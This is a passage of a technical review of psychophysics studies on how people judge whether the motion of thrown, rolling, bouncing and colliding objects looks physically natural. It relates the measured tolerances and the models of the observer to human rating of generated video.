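In the drawing tasks, about half of the students thought that a thrown ball gains speed after it leaves the hand. Under the one-property account, this should be an easy case, because the ball moves as a particle when spin and air have little effect. Hecht and Bertamini tested whether people also accept this gain in speed when they watch it.

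In their Experiment 4, 11 students in Munich watched one stick figure throw a ball to another, seen from the side against a flat background. The ball left the hand at either 10 or 45 degrees and followed a path shaped like that of a real throw. Only the pattern of horizontal speed differed between versions, and in the correct one the speed stayed constant. In the *early acceleration* version, the ball set off at 8.1 metres per second and sped up to 14.6 after the first fifth of its course. In other versions, the ball slowed down early, changed speed near the end, or moved faster or slower in the middle. The students could replay each throw before rating it from 0 (unnatural) to 12 (natural).

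People found early acceleration more natural than constant speed for shallow throws, but less natural for steep ones. In the shallow case, they preferred the wrong motion to the correct one, which is more troubling than failing to notice errors, as people did in the satellite study.

The students also rated balls that slowed down just before the catch somewhat higher than balls at constant speed. In steep throws they tolerated a horizontal slowdown soon after release, apparently because they expected gravity to slow a rising ball. Gravity slows only the ball's vertical motion, and Hecht and Bertamini conclude that viewers confused the vertical and horizontal components.

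The reported test (p = 0.005) compares launch angles. It is good evidence that early acceleration fared better in shallow throws than in steep ones, but it does not test whether early acceleration beat constant speed in the shallow throws. Each of the 11 students rated throws with nine speed patterns, two launch angles, two directions and two treatments of air resistance. So many ratings per person reduce the random noise in each student's answers, but they provide little evidence of how common the preference is among people in general.

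The throws at constant speed were not entirely correct either. To keep every path the same size on the screen, Hecht and Bertamini changed the strength of gravity from clip to clip. For shallow throws, it ranged from 1.4 to 5.6 metres per second squared, well below the real 9.8, so none of them was right for the scene at its stated scale. They justified this by earlier evidence that people are insensitive to changes in gravity. But shallow throws received an average rating of only 4.0 out of 12, against 5.2 for steep throws. The students may have been comparing clips that all looked somewhat wrong, in which case an extra burst of speed might have looked better than a throw that fell too slowly.

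Students found it easy to rate the throws but hard to say where a fault was. After each throw, they had to mark the part of the path that looked strange. Many were uncomfortable doing this, and their marks showed no obvious pattern, so Hecht and Bertamini did not analyse them. The researchers afterwards asked the students how a natural throw should look. Four correctly put the highest speed at the start, four put it about a third of the way along, and three put it near the catcher.

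### The same error in a fuller scene

Experiment 5 used a more realistic scene and gave a more reassuring result. Nine students in Bielefeld looked down on a checkerboard field as if from a high seat in a stadium, while a figure with jointed arms threw a shaded ball into a vat. The ball flew straight across the view or at one of three angles into the distance, and gravity was always 9.8 m/s². In the anomalous throws, the ball sped up or slowed down by a smaller or larger amount during roughly the first or last quarter of a second.

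The correct throws now received the highest average rating. Throws with early acceleration came second (p = 0.023 for the difference from correct motion), followed by those with early slowing and then those with acceleration or slowing near the end. Larger anomalies looked less natural than smaller ones.

Individual results were less uniform. Two of the nine people gave their highest ratings to throws that sped up after release. Two others rated only the correct throws well and treated every fault as equally bad. The remaining five rated correct throws highest but were more lenient towards early acceleration than towards the other faults. In a vote among the nine between a correct throw and one with early acceleration, the correct throw would presumably have won by seven to two.

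Nine people are too few to show how a larger group would vote. Two of the nine preferred the error, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 60% for the share of the population that would. Almost everyone could prefer correct motion, or a majority could prefer the error. Even this interval assumes that nine students at one university are a random sample.

The fuller scene may have helped, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. Hecht and Bertamini think the launch angle is the most likely cause, since the bias in Experiment 4 was strongest at 10 degrees and they give the angle in Experiment 5 as 22.5 degrees. The throws may have been steeper than that, because a ball that travels 30 metres and peaks at 6 metres, as theirs did, must leave the hand at more than 30 degrees. Experiment 5 therefore did not retest the shallow throw for which students had preferred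 the error. It also used correct gravity, which could have made constant speed look better.

The side view is a less likely cause of the bias. In Experiment 5, viewers distinguished correct from anomalous throws more clearly when the ball flew straight across the screen than when it flew into the distance.

In both experiments, viewers tolerated acceleration early in the flight better than most other faults, but the same change late in the flight looked worse to them. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people see the thrower as having some power over the ball, and that this power fades with distance. They also suggest that viewers project the movements of throwing and catching onto the ball. This would explain why slowing down before the end looked natural when a person was waiting to catch the ball, but not when the target was a vat. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results,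 and an experiment that varied only the catcher would test it better.

If the pattern is real, raters will be most lenient where an object leaves a hand. This would be a problem for judging robot video, where much of the important motion happens during grasping, pushing and release. It is unclear whether people would be as lenient with a mechanical gripper, since the thrower in these experiments was always a human figure.

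The results also complicate the claim that people judge particle motion well when they watch it. It is safer to conclude that watching usually corrects errors about an object's path but can leave errors about its speed along that path. A defender of the one-property account could say that viewers of the shallow throws treated a simple event as a complicated one, or that the stick-figure display left out too much. The 1992 animation study did find that the advantage of watching disappears when the information about motion is degraded, but Hecht and Bertamini's viewers could see the whole flight and replay it.

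Speed is harder to see. Runeson found in 1974 that objects moving at constant speed appear to speed up at the start and slow down towards the end, especially if they start from rest. Other work cited by Hecht and Bertamini found that people detect abrupt changes of speed best, but the change in the early-acceleration clips of Experiment 4 was smooth.

### What a flat screen leaves open

Almost all of these experiments used simplified computer graphics. Proffitt and Kaiser (1986) noted that researchers generally assume the differences between such graphics and natural events do not matter. The problem is slightly different for someone rating generated video, because they are judging the clip itself, although they still have to work out which three-dimensional event it depicts.

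*Human-Display Interactions* describes a display in which two pendulum weights swing towards each other, meet in the middle and move apart. Without shading, changes in size or one weight passing in front of the other, the display fits at least three events: the weights may be swinging past each other, colliding and bouncing back, or circling a common pivot in depth. A rater who sees them swing past each other in the same plane could report that one solid object went through another, while a rater who sees a collision would have nothing to report. The two raters would disagree because they saw different events, not because either made a mistake about physics.

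Photorealistic video removes much of this ambiguity because it has shadows, texture and objects that hide one another. But viewers still cannot always tell how large an object is. A ball that appears to fall slowly could be a nearby ball under weak gravity or a large one far away, and viewers cannot tell which unless something of known size appears beside it.

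## How large an error must be before motion looks wrong

The *tolerance* for a quantity such as speed or gravity is the range over which an experimenter can change it before people call the motion unnatural. Raters miss errors that lie well inside this range. Viewers who cannot tell a falling ball's size or distance have to accept a range of falling speeds. Even when the scene makes both clear, some tolerance remains because people do not perceive speed exactly. The range often extends further from the physically correct value on one side than on the other, so people may accept a large error in one direction and reject a smaller one in the other.

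### Real films at the wrong speed

The simplest way to measure how much error viewers tolerate is to play a real film too fast or too slowly. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019), in *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, did this with 22 films. Ten viewers watched excerpts of about one second and adjusted the playback to find the fastest and slowest speeds that still looked natural. For most films, they accepted speeds that differed from the real one by up to a factor of two. The range was clearly narrower for nine films of falling objects or moving bodies, such as juggling, a somersault and people walking.

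Viewers who tolerate an error in playback speed also tolerate a larger error in gravity. Playing a film at $s$ times its proper speed multiplies every velocity by $s$ and every acceleration by $s^2$. At double speed, a dropped stone falls as if gravity were four times as strong. Someone who accepts a fall played 20% too slowly is accepting gravity at 64% of its true strength.

Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that viewers accept many wrong speeds because they can explain them. A fountain in slow motion could be a thicker liquid, and a tree that sways too fast could be in a stronger wind, but a slow somersault has no such explanation. Viewers make similar allowances when they watch objects of unknown mass collide.

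These limits may not apply directly to rating work. The pictures were small, about 3.5 cm across for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen. The viewers also knew that only the speed would change, and they could compare one setting with the next. A rater who sees a clip at a single speed and is looking for any kind of fault could easily be more tolerant.

### A ball on a slope

Motion down a slope is a harder test, because the right acceleration depends on the angle. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, it follows from the conservation of energy. Rolling a distance $s$ down a slope of angle $\theta$ releases the energy $mgs\sin\theta$. The ball's forward motion takes up $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ of this and its spin another $\tfrac{1}{5}mv^2$, so $v^2 = \tfrac{10}{7}gs\sin\theta$. Since $v^2 = 2as$ for an object that accelerates steadily from rest,

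$$a = \tfrac{5}{7}\, g \sin\theta.$$

The acceleration is 2.3 metres per second squared on a slope of 19 degrees, 4.4 at 39 degrees and 6.1 at 60 degrees. It increases less with each added degree as the slope gets steeper.

Early experiments suggested that people have little feeling for this law. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* (Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues, 2018) reviews three of them. Bozzi showed viewers a square sliding down a line on a screen and asked which of several motions looked most like sliding without friction. They chose one in which the square sped up at first and then moved at constant speed, although a frictionless square would speed up all the way down. Hecht's viewers watched computer-drawn wheels roll down a slope and found very different patterns of acceleration equally natural. They judged mainly by the wheel's movement along the slope and tended to neglect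 its rotation, as the one-property account would predict. Rohrer animated a marble on curved slopes, either correctly or according to a common mistaken belief, and viewers rated the mistaken version more natural.

By the definitions used for generated video, Hecht's viewers missed the errors, while Bozzi's and Rohrer's preferred them. Yet people are good at catching or hitting balls that roll down real slopes, and even three-year-olds can do it. One explanation is that the brain handles vision for action and vision for judgment separately. Ceccarelli and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that the judgment experiments used abstract shapes on nearly empty screens, with little to show how big anything was or how far it had travelled.

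They therefore built a full-scale virtual version of their own laboratory. Participants wore stereo glasses and sat in front of four screens that filled most of their field of view. They saw furniture, three human figures and, nearby, a 1.8-metre ramp with a textured ball 13.5 cm wide. In the first experiment, the ball accelerated as it should on a slope of 19, 39 or 60 degrees, but the ramp was often at a different angle. Fifteen people tilted the ramp one degree at a time and replayed the motion until it looked as natural as they could make it. Each completed 405 trials and made an average of 23 adjustments per trial.

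When participants made adjustments, their median settings were 20 degrees for the ball that belonged on the 19-degree slope, 38 degrees for the one on the 39-degree slope, and 47 degrees for the one on the 60-degree slope. The first two settings are within a degree of correct. The third is 13 degrees too low, but the error in acceleration is smaller, since a ball on a 47-degree slope accelerates only about 16% less than one on a 60-degree slope.

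The second experiment reversed the task. The ramp stayed at a fixed angle while 15 people, five of whom had taken part before, adjusted the acceleration. Ceccarelli and colleagues report the settings as equivalent slope angles. Converting these with the rolling law gives the following median accelerations, in metres per second squared.

| Slope of the ramp | Correct acceleration | Chosen after starting at 2.3 | Chosen after starting at 4.5 | Chosen after starting at 6.1 |
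|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19° | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 39.5° | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 60° | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |

People chose higher accelerations for steeper slopes, so they had some sense of how slope affects acceleration. But their final settings depended strongly on the setting at the start of the trial. On the shallow ramp, those who began with a ball that was much too fast settled on about twice the correct acceleration. In both experiments, people who began with a wrong setting generally ended further from the correct one than those who began with it. The only exception in the table is the middle ramp, where a slow start offset a general preference for balls that were slightly too fast. Even when they began with the correct setting, people made the ball on the shallow ramp about a third too fast.

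In a third experiment, the ramp always started at 40 degrees, while the ball moved as it would on a ramp at 25 or 55 degrees. Another group of 15, including four people from the first experiment, only had to say whether the ramp was too steep or not steep enough, and the computer adjusted it. The median final angles were 29.75 and 50.25 degrees. Ceccarelli and colleagues fairly call this generally accurate, but both medians were shifted towards the starting angle by about a third of the distance to it. A tendency to avoid extreme answers would also produce this pattern.

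Raters usually judge a clip without being able to adjust its physics. The closest equivalent in these experiments is a trial in which someone accepted the first motion unchanged, which happened in 561 trials of the first experiment, about 9% of the total. For the slowest ball, 81% of these approvals were for the correct ramp. For the middle ball, only 35% were, and 47% were for a ramp 21 degrees too steep.

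The full-scale room probably helped, but the experiments do not prove it, because Ceccarelli and colleagues did not repeat their task on a bare screen. Their participants also adjusted a motion over many replays, which is a different task from rating a finished animation. The results do show that people have some usable expectations about rolling balls.

### Half and double gravity

The same laboratory then asked for a yes-or-no judgment, which is closer to what raters give. In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* (La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2020), 16 people watched a virtual ball roll down a gentle ramp and fall off the end. They tried to hit the ball with a hand-held object and then reported whether its motion had looked natural.

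The experimenters set gravity separately for the ramp and the fall. One condition used normal gravity throughout. Two others used half or double gravity throughout, so gravity was consistent but wrong. In the last two, the ball rolled under normal gravity and then fell under half or double gravity.

The median share of "natural" answers was 83% for correct gravity and between 27% and 67% for the four altered conditions. Subtracting each altered median from 83% gives a rough Youden's J of 0.16 for the most accepted altered condition and 0.56 for the least accepted. People therefore detected factor-of-two errors in gravity, but in at least one altered condition the typical participant still judged the motion natural about two-thirds of the time.

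The participants could also use the timing of their own swings as evidence, which raters who only watch cannot do. They timed their swings accurately only under normal gravity, and their verdicts depended partly on how well they had done. In some sessions, the experimenters hid the ball during its fall, which made no significant difference to the verdicts. A mistimed swing gave participants evidence about the fall even when they could not see it. The figures may therefore overstate how well ordinary raters would judge the same clips.

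Surroundings seem to matter here too. La Scaleia and colleagues mention an experiment in which people watched two thrown balls against a blank background and needed large differences in gravity to say which ball was under the stronger pull. People are generally poor at seeing acceleration directly. *Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity* (La Scaleia, Zago and colleagues, 2014) cites a threshold of about 25% for noticing a change of speed in displays like the ones it used. In that study, 12 people adjusted a dot swinging along an arc until its speed looked constant. When the arc was placed like that of an upright pendulum, they chose a motion close to a real pendulum's, fast in the middle and slow at the ends, apparently without noticing changes of speed that fitted a familiar event.

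A pendulum's rhythm is easier to judge, because its length is visible and its motion repeats. Pittenger found in 1990 that viewers noticed errors as small as 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in a pendulum's period. A one-metre pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth, so such an error would be 5% to 10% of its period, equivalent to an error of roughly 10% to 20% in gravity.

### Jumps and throws

In the film experiment, people were relatively strict about bodies in motion. A jump offers a good test of whether this strictness follows physics, because gravity ties its height to its duration. A person who rises by a height $h$ stays in the air for

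$$t = 2\sqrt{2h/g},$$

which is about half a second for a 30 cm jump. If an animator doubles the height, the jump must last 1.41 times as long to stay correct.

Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion*, took recordings of five people jumping and reduced each body to a set of moving dots. They then scaled the height and duration of the jumps independently, each by one of nine factors from 0.5 to 2. Thirty-two online participants rated how natural the speed of the jump looked in each of the 81 combinations.

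Ratings tended to be high when height and duration changed together as the formula requires, even if the jump was much higher or lower than the recorded one. Viewers were therefore responding to the relation between height and duration, not simply to the original speed. They rated a jump with double the height and half the duration, which implies gravity eight times too strong, as less natural than one with half the height and double the duration, which implies gravity eight times too weak. This is consistent with annotators' leniency towards slow motion in generated video.

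Viewers disagreed much more than the averages show. Mean ratings ranged only from about 0.2 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so viewers did not generally accept or reject any combination. Long, high jumps also scored better than short, low ones under the same gravity. Yokosaka and colleagues suspect that very short jumps gave viewers too little time to judge.

Computer-graphics researchers have studied jumps because games join and edit recordings of human movement, and the joins can break the laws of motion. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors of different sizes to animated human jumps and measured how well people detected them. Errors in horizontal velocity were easier to detect than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration was easier to detect than added deceleration.

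*Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) later compared characters that looked more or less human. The type and size of an error affected detection in much the same way for all the characters, but people noticed some types more readily on the more human ones. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may have helped viewers detect errors. The researchers tested whether viewers were noticing a mismatch between the preparation and the flight, and found no evidence that they were.

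The same flight error may therefore be more obvious in a clip of a person than in a clip of a ball. The source of the motion also matters. *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* describes experiments in which people judged throws with altered release speeds. The pattern of sensitivity reversed when a ramp launched the ball instead of a person. This adds to the doubt about applying results from human throwers to robot grippers.

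### Bounces that gain or lose energy

A bouncing ball can break the conservation of energy in plain sight. The *coefficient of restitution*, $C$, is the ball's speed just after it hits the floor divided by its speed just before. The height of a bounce depends on the square of that speed, so

$$h_1 = C^2 h_0.$$

With $C = 0.9$, a ball returns to 81% of the height it fell from. With $C = 1.1$, it rises to 121%, which is impossible without a hidden source of energy.

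Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel (2023), in *The psychophysics of bouncing*, describe an earlier experiment that tested both gains and losses in speed. Twelve people watched a simulated ball bounce across a landscape, with values of $C$ from 0.6 to 1.2, and rated how natural it looked. If a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counts as approval, they approved 66% of the bounces with $C = 0.9$ but only 6% of those with $C = 1.1$. That gives a J of about 0.6, which is high for such a modest gain.

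Viewers were much less strict about a ball that lost a lot of energy. At $C = 0.6$, the ball returns to only 36% of its earlier height, and viewers approved half of these bounces, with about as many ratings of 1 as of 5. Such a bounce breaks no physical law, because a soft ball really does behave this way. Approving it is a mistake only if the ball is plainly made of something springier. The experiment shows that people detect gains in energy, but it cannot show how well they detect impossible losses.

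The same experiment included clips in which gravity changed steadily. Viewers approved 69% of the clips with constant gravity and 32% of those in which it weakened fastest. When gravity grew stronger, they approved 74% to 78%, slightly more than for correct motion. By the end of the longest clips, the fastest-growing gravity had reached 2.8 times its normal strength.

The difference in approval was too small to establish a preference, so the experimenters checked whether people could see the change. Five new viewers practised telling clips with growing gravity from clips with normal gravity, with feedback, and generally succeeded. When asked to choose the more natural clip, four showed no reliable preference, and the fifth almost always chose the faulty one, with growing gravity. Two more viewers, who got clearer instructions, also told the clips apart and preferred the faulty ones. Seven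 people are too few to show how common this preference is, but the results show that a person can see the difference between two clips and still judge the faulty one more natural.

One likely reason is the rhythm of the bounces. A real ball bounces at shorter and shorter intervals as it loses height. If gravity increases during the motion, the intervals shorten further and the pattern still looks familiar, but if gravity weakens, the intervals can lengthen and the ball seems to float.

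Vicovaro and colleagues used a much simpler display, a black disc that fell onto a bar at the bottom of a grey screen. Thirty participants classified each clip as a physical bounce, the motion of something alive, or neither. When the disc bounced three times, people were much more likely to see it as alive if $C$ was above 1. When it bounced once, this cue was no longer important. A single high bounce might result from a fast fall, but three bounces of growing height are hard to explain. In the earlier experiment, impossible bounces also looked worse in longer clips. Raters who see only one bounce may therefore miss a gain in energy that they would notice in a longer clip.

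People in the 2023 study were also more likely to see a physical bounce when gravity was weaker than normal. Vicovaro and colleagues connect this with evidence that people believe objects fall much more slowly than they really do. The small display may also have contributed. The disc had about 8.5 cm to fall, which takes a real object 0.13 seconds, or eight frames on their screen, so viewers may have favoured weaker gravity partly because it gave them time to see what happened.

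People seem to tolerate a wrong tempo more easily than a wrong pattern, which may explain why they tolerate constant weak gravity better than gravity that weakens during the flight. Under constant weak gravity, a ball takes as long to rise as to fall, just like a real ball, and only the tempo is wrong. When gravity weakens during the flight, the ball rises faster than it falls. This difference matters for video generators because they can make a fall too slow while keeping its pattern right.

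### Collisions between two balls

The most detailed thresholds come from collisions. Kaiser and Proffitt's 1987 study used a *staircase* procedure. Within a series of clips, the error grows after each clip the viewer calls natural and shrinks after each one the viewer calls distorted. It ends up hovering around the size at which the viewer would give either answer half the time, and the threshold is the average error at the last few turning points. Clips from several series are mixed in random order so the viewer can't guess what is coming.

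O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, repeated this work with shaded three-dimensional balls. A moving ball struck a stationary one, and the experimenters altered the balls' directions or speeds after the collision, or the timing of the contact. Groups of 14 or 15 viewers judged the results. They knew that the balls had equal mass and that they should imagine the scene in outer space, without gravity or friction.

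Yeh, Reinman and colleagues (2009) report in *Fool Me Twice* that viewers accepted balls that left a collision up to 40% too slowly or 50% too fast. Viewers also accepted direction errors of up to about 50 degrees one way and 60 the other. Making both balls 50% faster multiplies their kinetic energy by 2.25, and no choice of masses could make such a collision correct.

These limits do not mean that nobody notices a smaller error. They mark the point where half of the answers are still "natural". To estimate the rest, O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped curve, which reduces to

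$$p(x) = 2^{-(x/x_{50})^2},$$

where $x$ is the size of the error and $x_{50}$ is the threshold. For balls that leave too fast, $x_{50}$ is 50%. The curve then predicts that people will accept 84% of clips with a 25% increase in speed, and 6% of clips in which the speed has doubled. It also assumes that they accept every correct clip, so J would be 0.16 for the smaller error and 0.94 for the larger. Real viewers sometimes reject correct motion, which would lower both values. The curve is a convenient assumption fitted to a single measured point on each side.

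The direction of an error mattered as well as its size. Viewers tolerated an increase in speed better than a decrease, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05). They also preferred the balls to fly apart at too wide an angle rather than too narrow a one. They accepted a struck ball that veered too far from the first ball's original path, whether that took it upwards or downwards. Kaiser and Proffitt had found more tolerance when the struck ball went too far downwards and attributed this to an expectation of gravity, but in their clips the moving ball always hit the other from above. O'Sullivan and colleagues also had it hit from below, and viewers then tolerated errors upwards.

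Viewers tolerated much smaller errors in the direction of the struck ball than in the direction of the ball that hit it. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that this is because people were watching the struck ball. If they are right, viewers can miss an error because it affects an object they aren't watching.

To test spin, the experimenters replaced the stationary ball with a block or a more complicated shape. Viewers tolerated large errors, up to 20 radians per second too slow and 60 too fast, or roughly three and ten turns per second. They strongly preferred too much spin to too little, and they complained more about the difficulty of this task than of any other. Accepting errors was also reasonable here, because a wrong rate of spin would have been right for an object of a different density. O'Sullivan and Dingliana had earlier found that adding a random spin could hide a faulty collision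 and sometimes looked more plausible than the correct response.

People were much stricter about contact. On average, they accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between the impact and the struck ball's movement, and a visible gap of only about a millimetre between the balls at impact. They accepted much larger gaps when the camera angle hid them. Raters should therefore be good at catching objects that move before anything touches them, provided the gap is clearly visible.

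The repeated study also shows how much a threshold depends on the display. O'Sullivan's viewers accepted angular errors almost twice as large as those Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers accepted. The balls were four times as wide as the original flat discs, the screen was larger, and the depth in the scene may have made directions harder to judge. Kaiser and Proffitt found that viewers had no tolerance for a ball that started moving before contact.

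### Crowded scenes

A detailed background gives viewers a sense of scale, but other moving objects can distract them from an error. O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that people were less likely to notice a faulty collision when it happened away from where they were looking or among many similar objects.

Yeh and colleagues argue that thresholds from two balls are far too strict for scenes like the one they simulated, in which a building with ten human figures inside comes under cannon fire and two cars crash into its walls. Physics software for games processes the contacts between objects one at a time, and no order is the correct one. Changing the order altered some objects' speeds by a factor of more than five and some directions by almost 100 degrees. These differences were well beyond the two-ball thresholds, but both versions looked right to the researchers.

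This is weaker evidence than a threshold experiment, because Yeh and colleagues relied on their own inspection instead of testing other viewers. The largest differences were also less dramatic than they sound, because many lasted only a frame or two, and a tiny change is a large percentage of the speed of a brick that is barely moving. But a generated street or kitchen scene resembles their building more than it resembles two balls in empty space, so the collision thresholds probably underestimate how large an error raters would accept.

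The table lists the tolerances from these experiments. Most are averages or medians from small groups, and a different display or starting point could change them considerably.

| Quantity | Measured tolerance | Viewing conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback speed, most scenes | Up to about twice or half the real speed | One-second excerpts of real films, 10 viewers | Kobayashi and Motoyoshi |
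| Playback speed, falling objects and human movement | Clearly narrower | Same films and viewers | Kobayashi and Motoyoshi |
| Slope for a rolling ball | Median settings of 20°, 38° and 47° for correct slopes of 19°, 39° and 60° | Full-scale virtual room, 15 viewers | Ceccarelli and colleagues |
| Acceleration on a fixed slope | Median settings from 17% too low to about twice the correct value, depending on slope and starting point | Same virtual room, 15 viewers | Ceccarelli and colleagues |
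| Gravity, halved or doubled | 27% to 67% "natural", against 83% for correct gravity | Virtual room, 16 people who also tried to hit the ball | La Scaleia and colleagues |
| Height and duration of a jump | Best ratings when duration changes with the square root of height; too slow beats too quick | Figures made of dots, 32 online viewers | Yokosaka and colleagues |
| Velocity during a jump | Less tolerance for horizontal than vertical errors, and for acceleration than deceleration | Animated human characters | Reitsma and Pollard |
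| Speed kept in a bounce | Viewers accept losses more readily than gains and reject a 10% gain | Repeated bounces in a simulated landscape, 12 viewers | Earlier experiment described by Vicovaro and colleagues |
| Gravity that changes during a clip | Viewers accept growth and reject weakening | Same landscape and viewers | Earlier experiment described by Vicovaro and colleagues |
| Speed after a collision | 40% too slow to 50% too fast | Two balls without gravity, 14 viewers | O’Sullivan and colleagues, figures from Yeh and colleagues |
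| Direction after a collision | About 50° one way and 60° the other | Two balls without gravity, 15 viewers | O’Sullivan and colleagues, figures from Yeh and colleagues |
| Spin after a collision | 20 radians per second too slow to 60 too fast | Ball striking a block or more complex shape, 14 viewers | O’Sullivan and colleagues, figures from Yeh and colleagues |
| Delay at contact | 60 milliseconds | Two balls without gravity | O’Sullivan and colleagues |
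| Visible gap at contact | About 1 millimetre | Two balls without gravity | O’Sullivan and colleagues, figure from Yeh and colleagues |

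## Models of the human observer and the errors they predict

The tolerances were measured on particular displays, such as two balls in empty space or a ball on a ramp. Video generators also make errors that no laboratory has measured, and predicting how raters will judge those errors requires a theory of how people judge physical plausibility. Psychologists have two main theories. In the first, people mentally simulate correct physics but see the scene imprecisely. In the second, they use simple rules or simulate only part of the scene. The difference matters because a large panel of raters can make up for some kinds of imprecision, but not for a wrong rule that all the raters use.

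### Correct physics, seen imprecisely

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that the mind works somewhat like the physics software in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person first estimates where each block is, with some error. They imagine what happens next in several slightly different versions of the scene, all consistent with what they saw, and base their answer on how many blocks fall on average.

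The team built a computer model of this process and compared it with 13 people, who rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. The model fitted best when the error in a block's position had a standard deviation of 20% of the block's shorter side and the tower also received a very light tap. Its predictions then correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for physics without noise. People's answers matched the true outcome only 66% of the time. Their answers varied about as much as they would if each person imagined three to seven outcomes per tower.

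A rater has a different task, because the clip already shows an outcome. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, applied the same idea to people who watch an event and judge what happened. In their *noisy Newton* model, a viewer perceives speeds, gaps and delays with some error, and the error in a quantity grows roughly in proportion to its size. The viewer then combines the percept with prior expectations using Bayes' rule:

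$$p(\text{event} \mid \text{percept}) \propto p(\text{percept} \mid \text{event}) \times p(\text{event})$$

The last term is how common the viewer expects such an event to be. The term before it is how likely the event is to produce that percept, given the laws of mechanics and the viewer's imprecise eyesight.

### One error at two levels of noise

Suppose one ball hits another, and the second ball starts to move 60 milliseconds late. Before watching, the viewer considers two possibilities equally likely: a real collision with no delay, or a faulty clip with a delay of anything up to 250 milliseconds. The viewer's timing errors follow a bell curve, which is narrow for someone with a clear view and wide for someone with a poor one. The first two rows below assume that the viewer perceives the delay as exactly 60 milliseconds. The other rows allow the perceived delay to vary from one viewing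 to the next.

| | Clear view (standard deviation 20 ms) | Poor view (standard deviation 60 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the viewer gives to a real collision | 5% | 55% |
| The same, if they expect 80% of clips to be correct | 18% | 83% |
| Correct clips accepted | 97% | 87% |
| Faulty clips accepted | 12% | 55% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The viewer usually catches the error when the view is clear, but accepts most of the faulty clips when it is poor, because a clip with no delay could easily seem to have one of 60 milliseconds. The second row shows how much expectations matter when the view is poor, since a viewer who trusts the generator will accept more faulty clips.

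The psychologist Albert Michotte produced a similar change by moving his viewers farther away. They saw one object strike and launch another from 1.5 metres, but saw one object pass the other when they watched the same display from six or seven metres. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people with a poor view rely more on what they expect, and that objects at uncertain depths miss each other more often than they collide. If so, raters who watch small or blurred clips may not notice a collision, and so have no reason to object to its physics.

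### Errors that noise makes lopsided

In one of their experiments, Sanborn and colleagues asked 30 people to judge collisions between two blocks of equal mass, with varying speeds, gaps and delays. People were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a collision when the struck block left at no more than half the incoming speed than when it left at at least twice the incoming speed. The model predicted a difference of 7 points in the same direction. If the incoming block stops dead, the struck block leaves at the incoming speed multiplied by the coefficient of restitution. This coefficient lies between zero and one, so the struck block can leave more slowly than the incoming block arrived, but not faster.

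This fits the finding that viewers accept bounces that lose energy more readily than bounces that gain it. O'Sullivan's collision thresholds of 40% too slow and 50% too fast also fit, although the second percentage is larger, if perceptual error grows in proportion to speed. The thresholds should then be compared as ratios. A ball that is 40% too slow is wrong by a factor of 1.67, and one that is 50% too fast by a factor of 1.5, so by this measure those viewers were slightly more lenient towards slow balls.

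One result does not fit the simple version of the model. People accepted collisions with a 15-millisecond delay more often than collisions with a 5-millisecond delay, although hard objects separate almost at once. Sanborn and colleagues point out that many familiar contacts last longer. A finger touches a light switch for about 30 milliseconds, for example. People may therefore prefer a slightly delayed collision to a physically accurate one, although 15 milliseconds is less than one frame of most video.

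People's mental simulation of motion can also add noise. *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* describes an experiment in which people predicted where a moving object would go after it disappeared from view and bounced. Explaining their answers required noise in the imagined motion as well as imprecise eyesight. Their predictions also leaned towards places where they expected objects to end up. Raters should therefore be more forgiving when an object goes behind something and comes out in slightly the wrong place or at slightly the wrong time.

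Simulation also predicts people's judgments about liquids well. Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, asked people to predict how water and honey would flow around obstacles. A simulation with only about a hundred particles matched their answers better than simple heuristics or a neural network. People consistently underestimated the energy of a splashing liquid, so a generated splash that is too weak might look more plausible than a correct one. But the participants mostly judged still pictures, and people may do better when they watch the splash, as they do with the classic path problems.

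### The case for rules

*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) argues that simulation explains at most a small part of how people reason about physics. Many errors seem too large and too regular to come from noise. For example, people make basic mistakes about balance beams, even though these obey the same laws as block towers and could turn up among randomly built ones. People also find a gyroscope's behavior hard to believe when they hold one, although the physics engine that Battaglia's team used can simulate it. Physicists did not fully understand how a bicycle moves until 2011, so most people are unlikely to be simulating its motion correctly.

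In other cases, people can answer questions that would be hard to answer by simulation. If someone shakes a closed box full of odd-shaped objects, simulating their motion is very hard, but knowing that things in a closed container stay there is enough to predict that none will fall out. Davis and Marcus cite an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation matched their answers in most cases, but when the layout allowed the ball to reach only one of the targets first, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

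The same person can also seem to use different physics in different tasks. Smith, Battaglia and Vul repeated the cut-pendulum problem and found that people drew the falling weight's path very inaccurately. The same people were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight, or a blade to cut the string so that the weight landed on target. Davis and Marcus conclude that the theory makes no general predictions until someone can say which tasks people use the simulation for.

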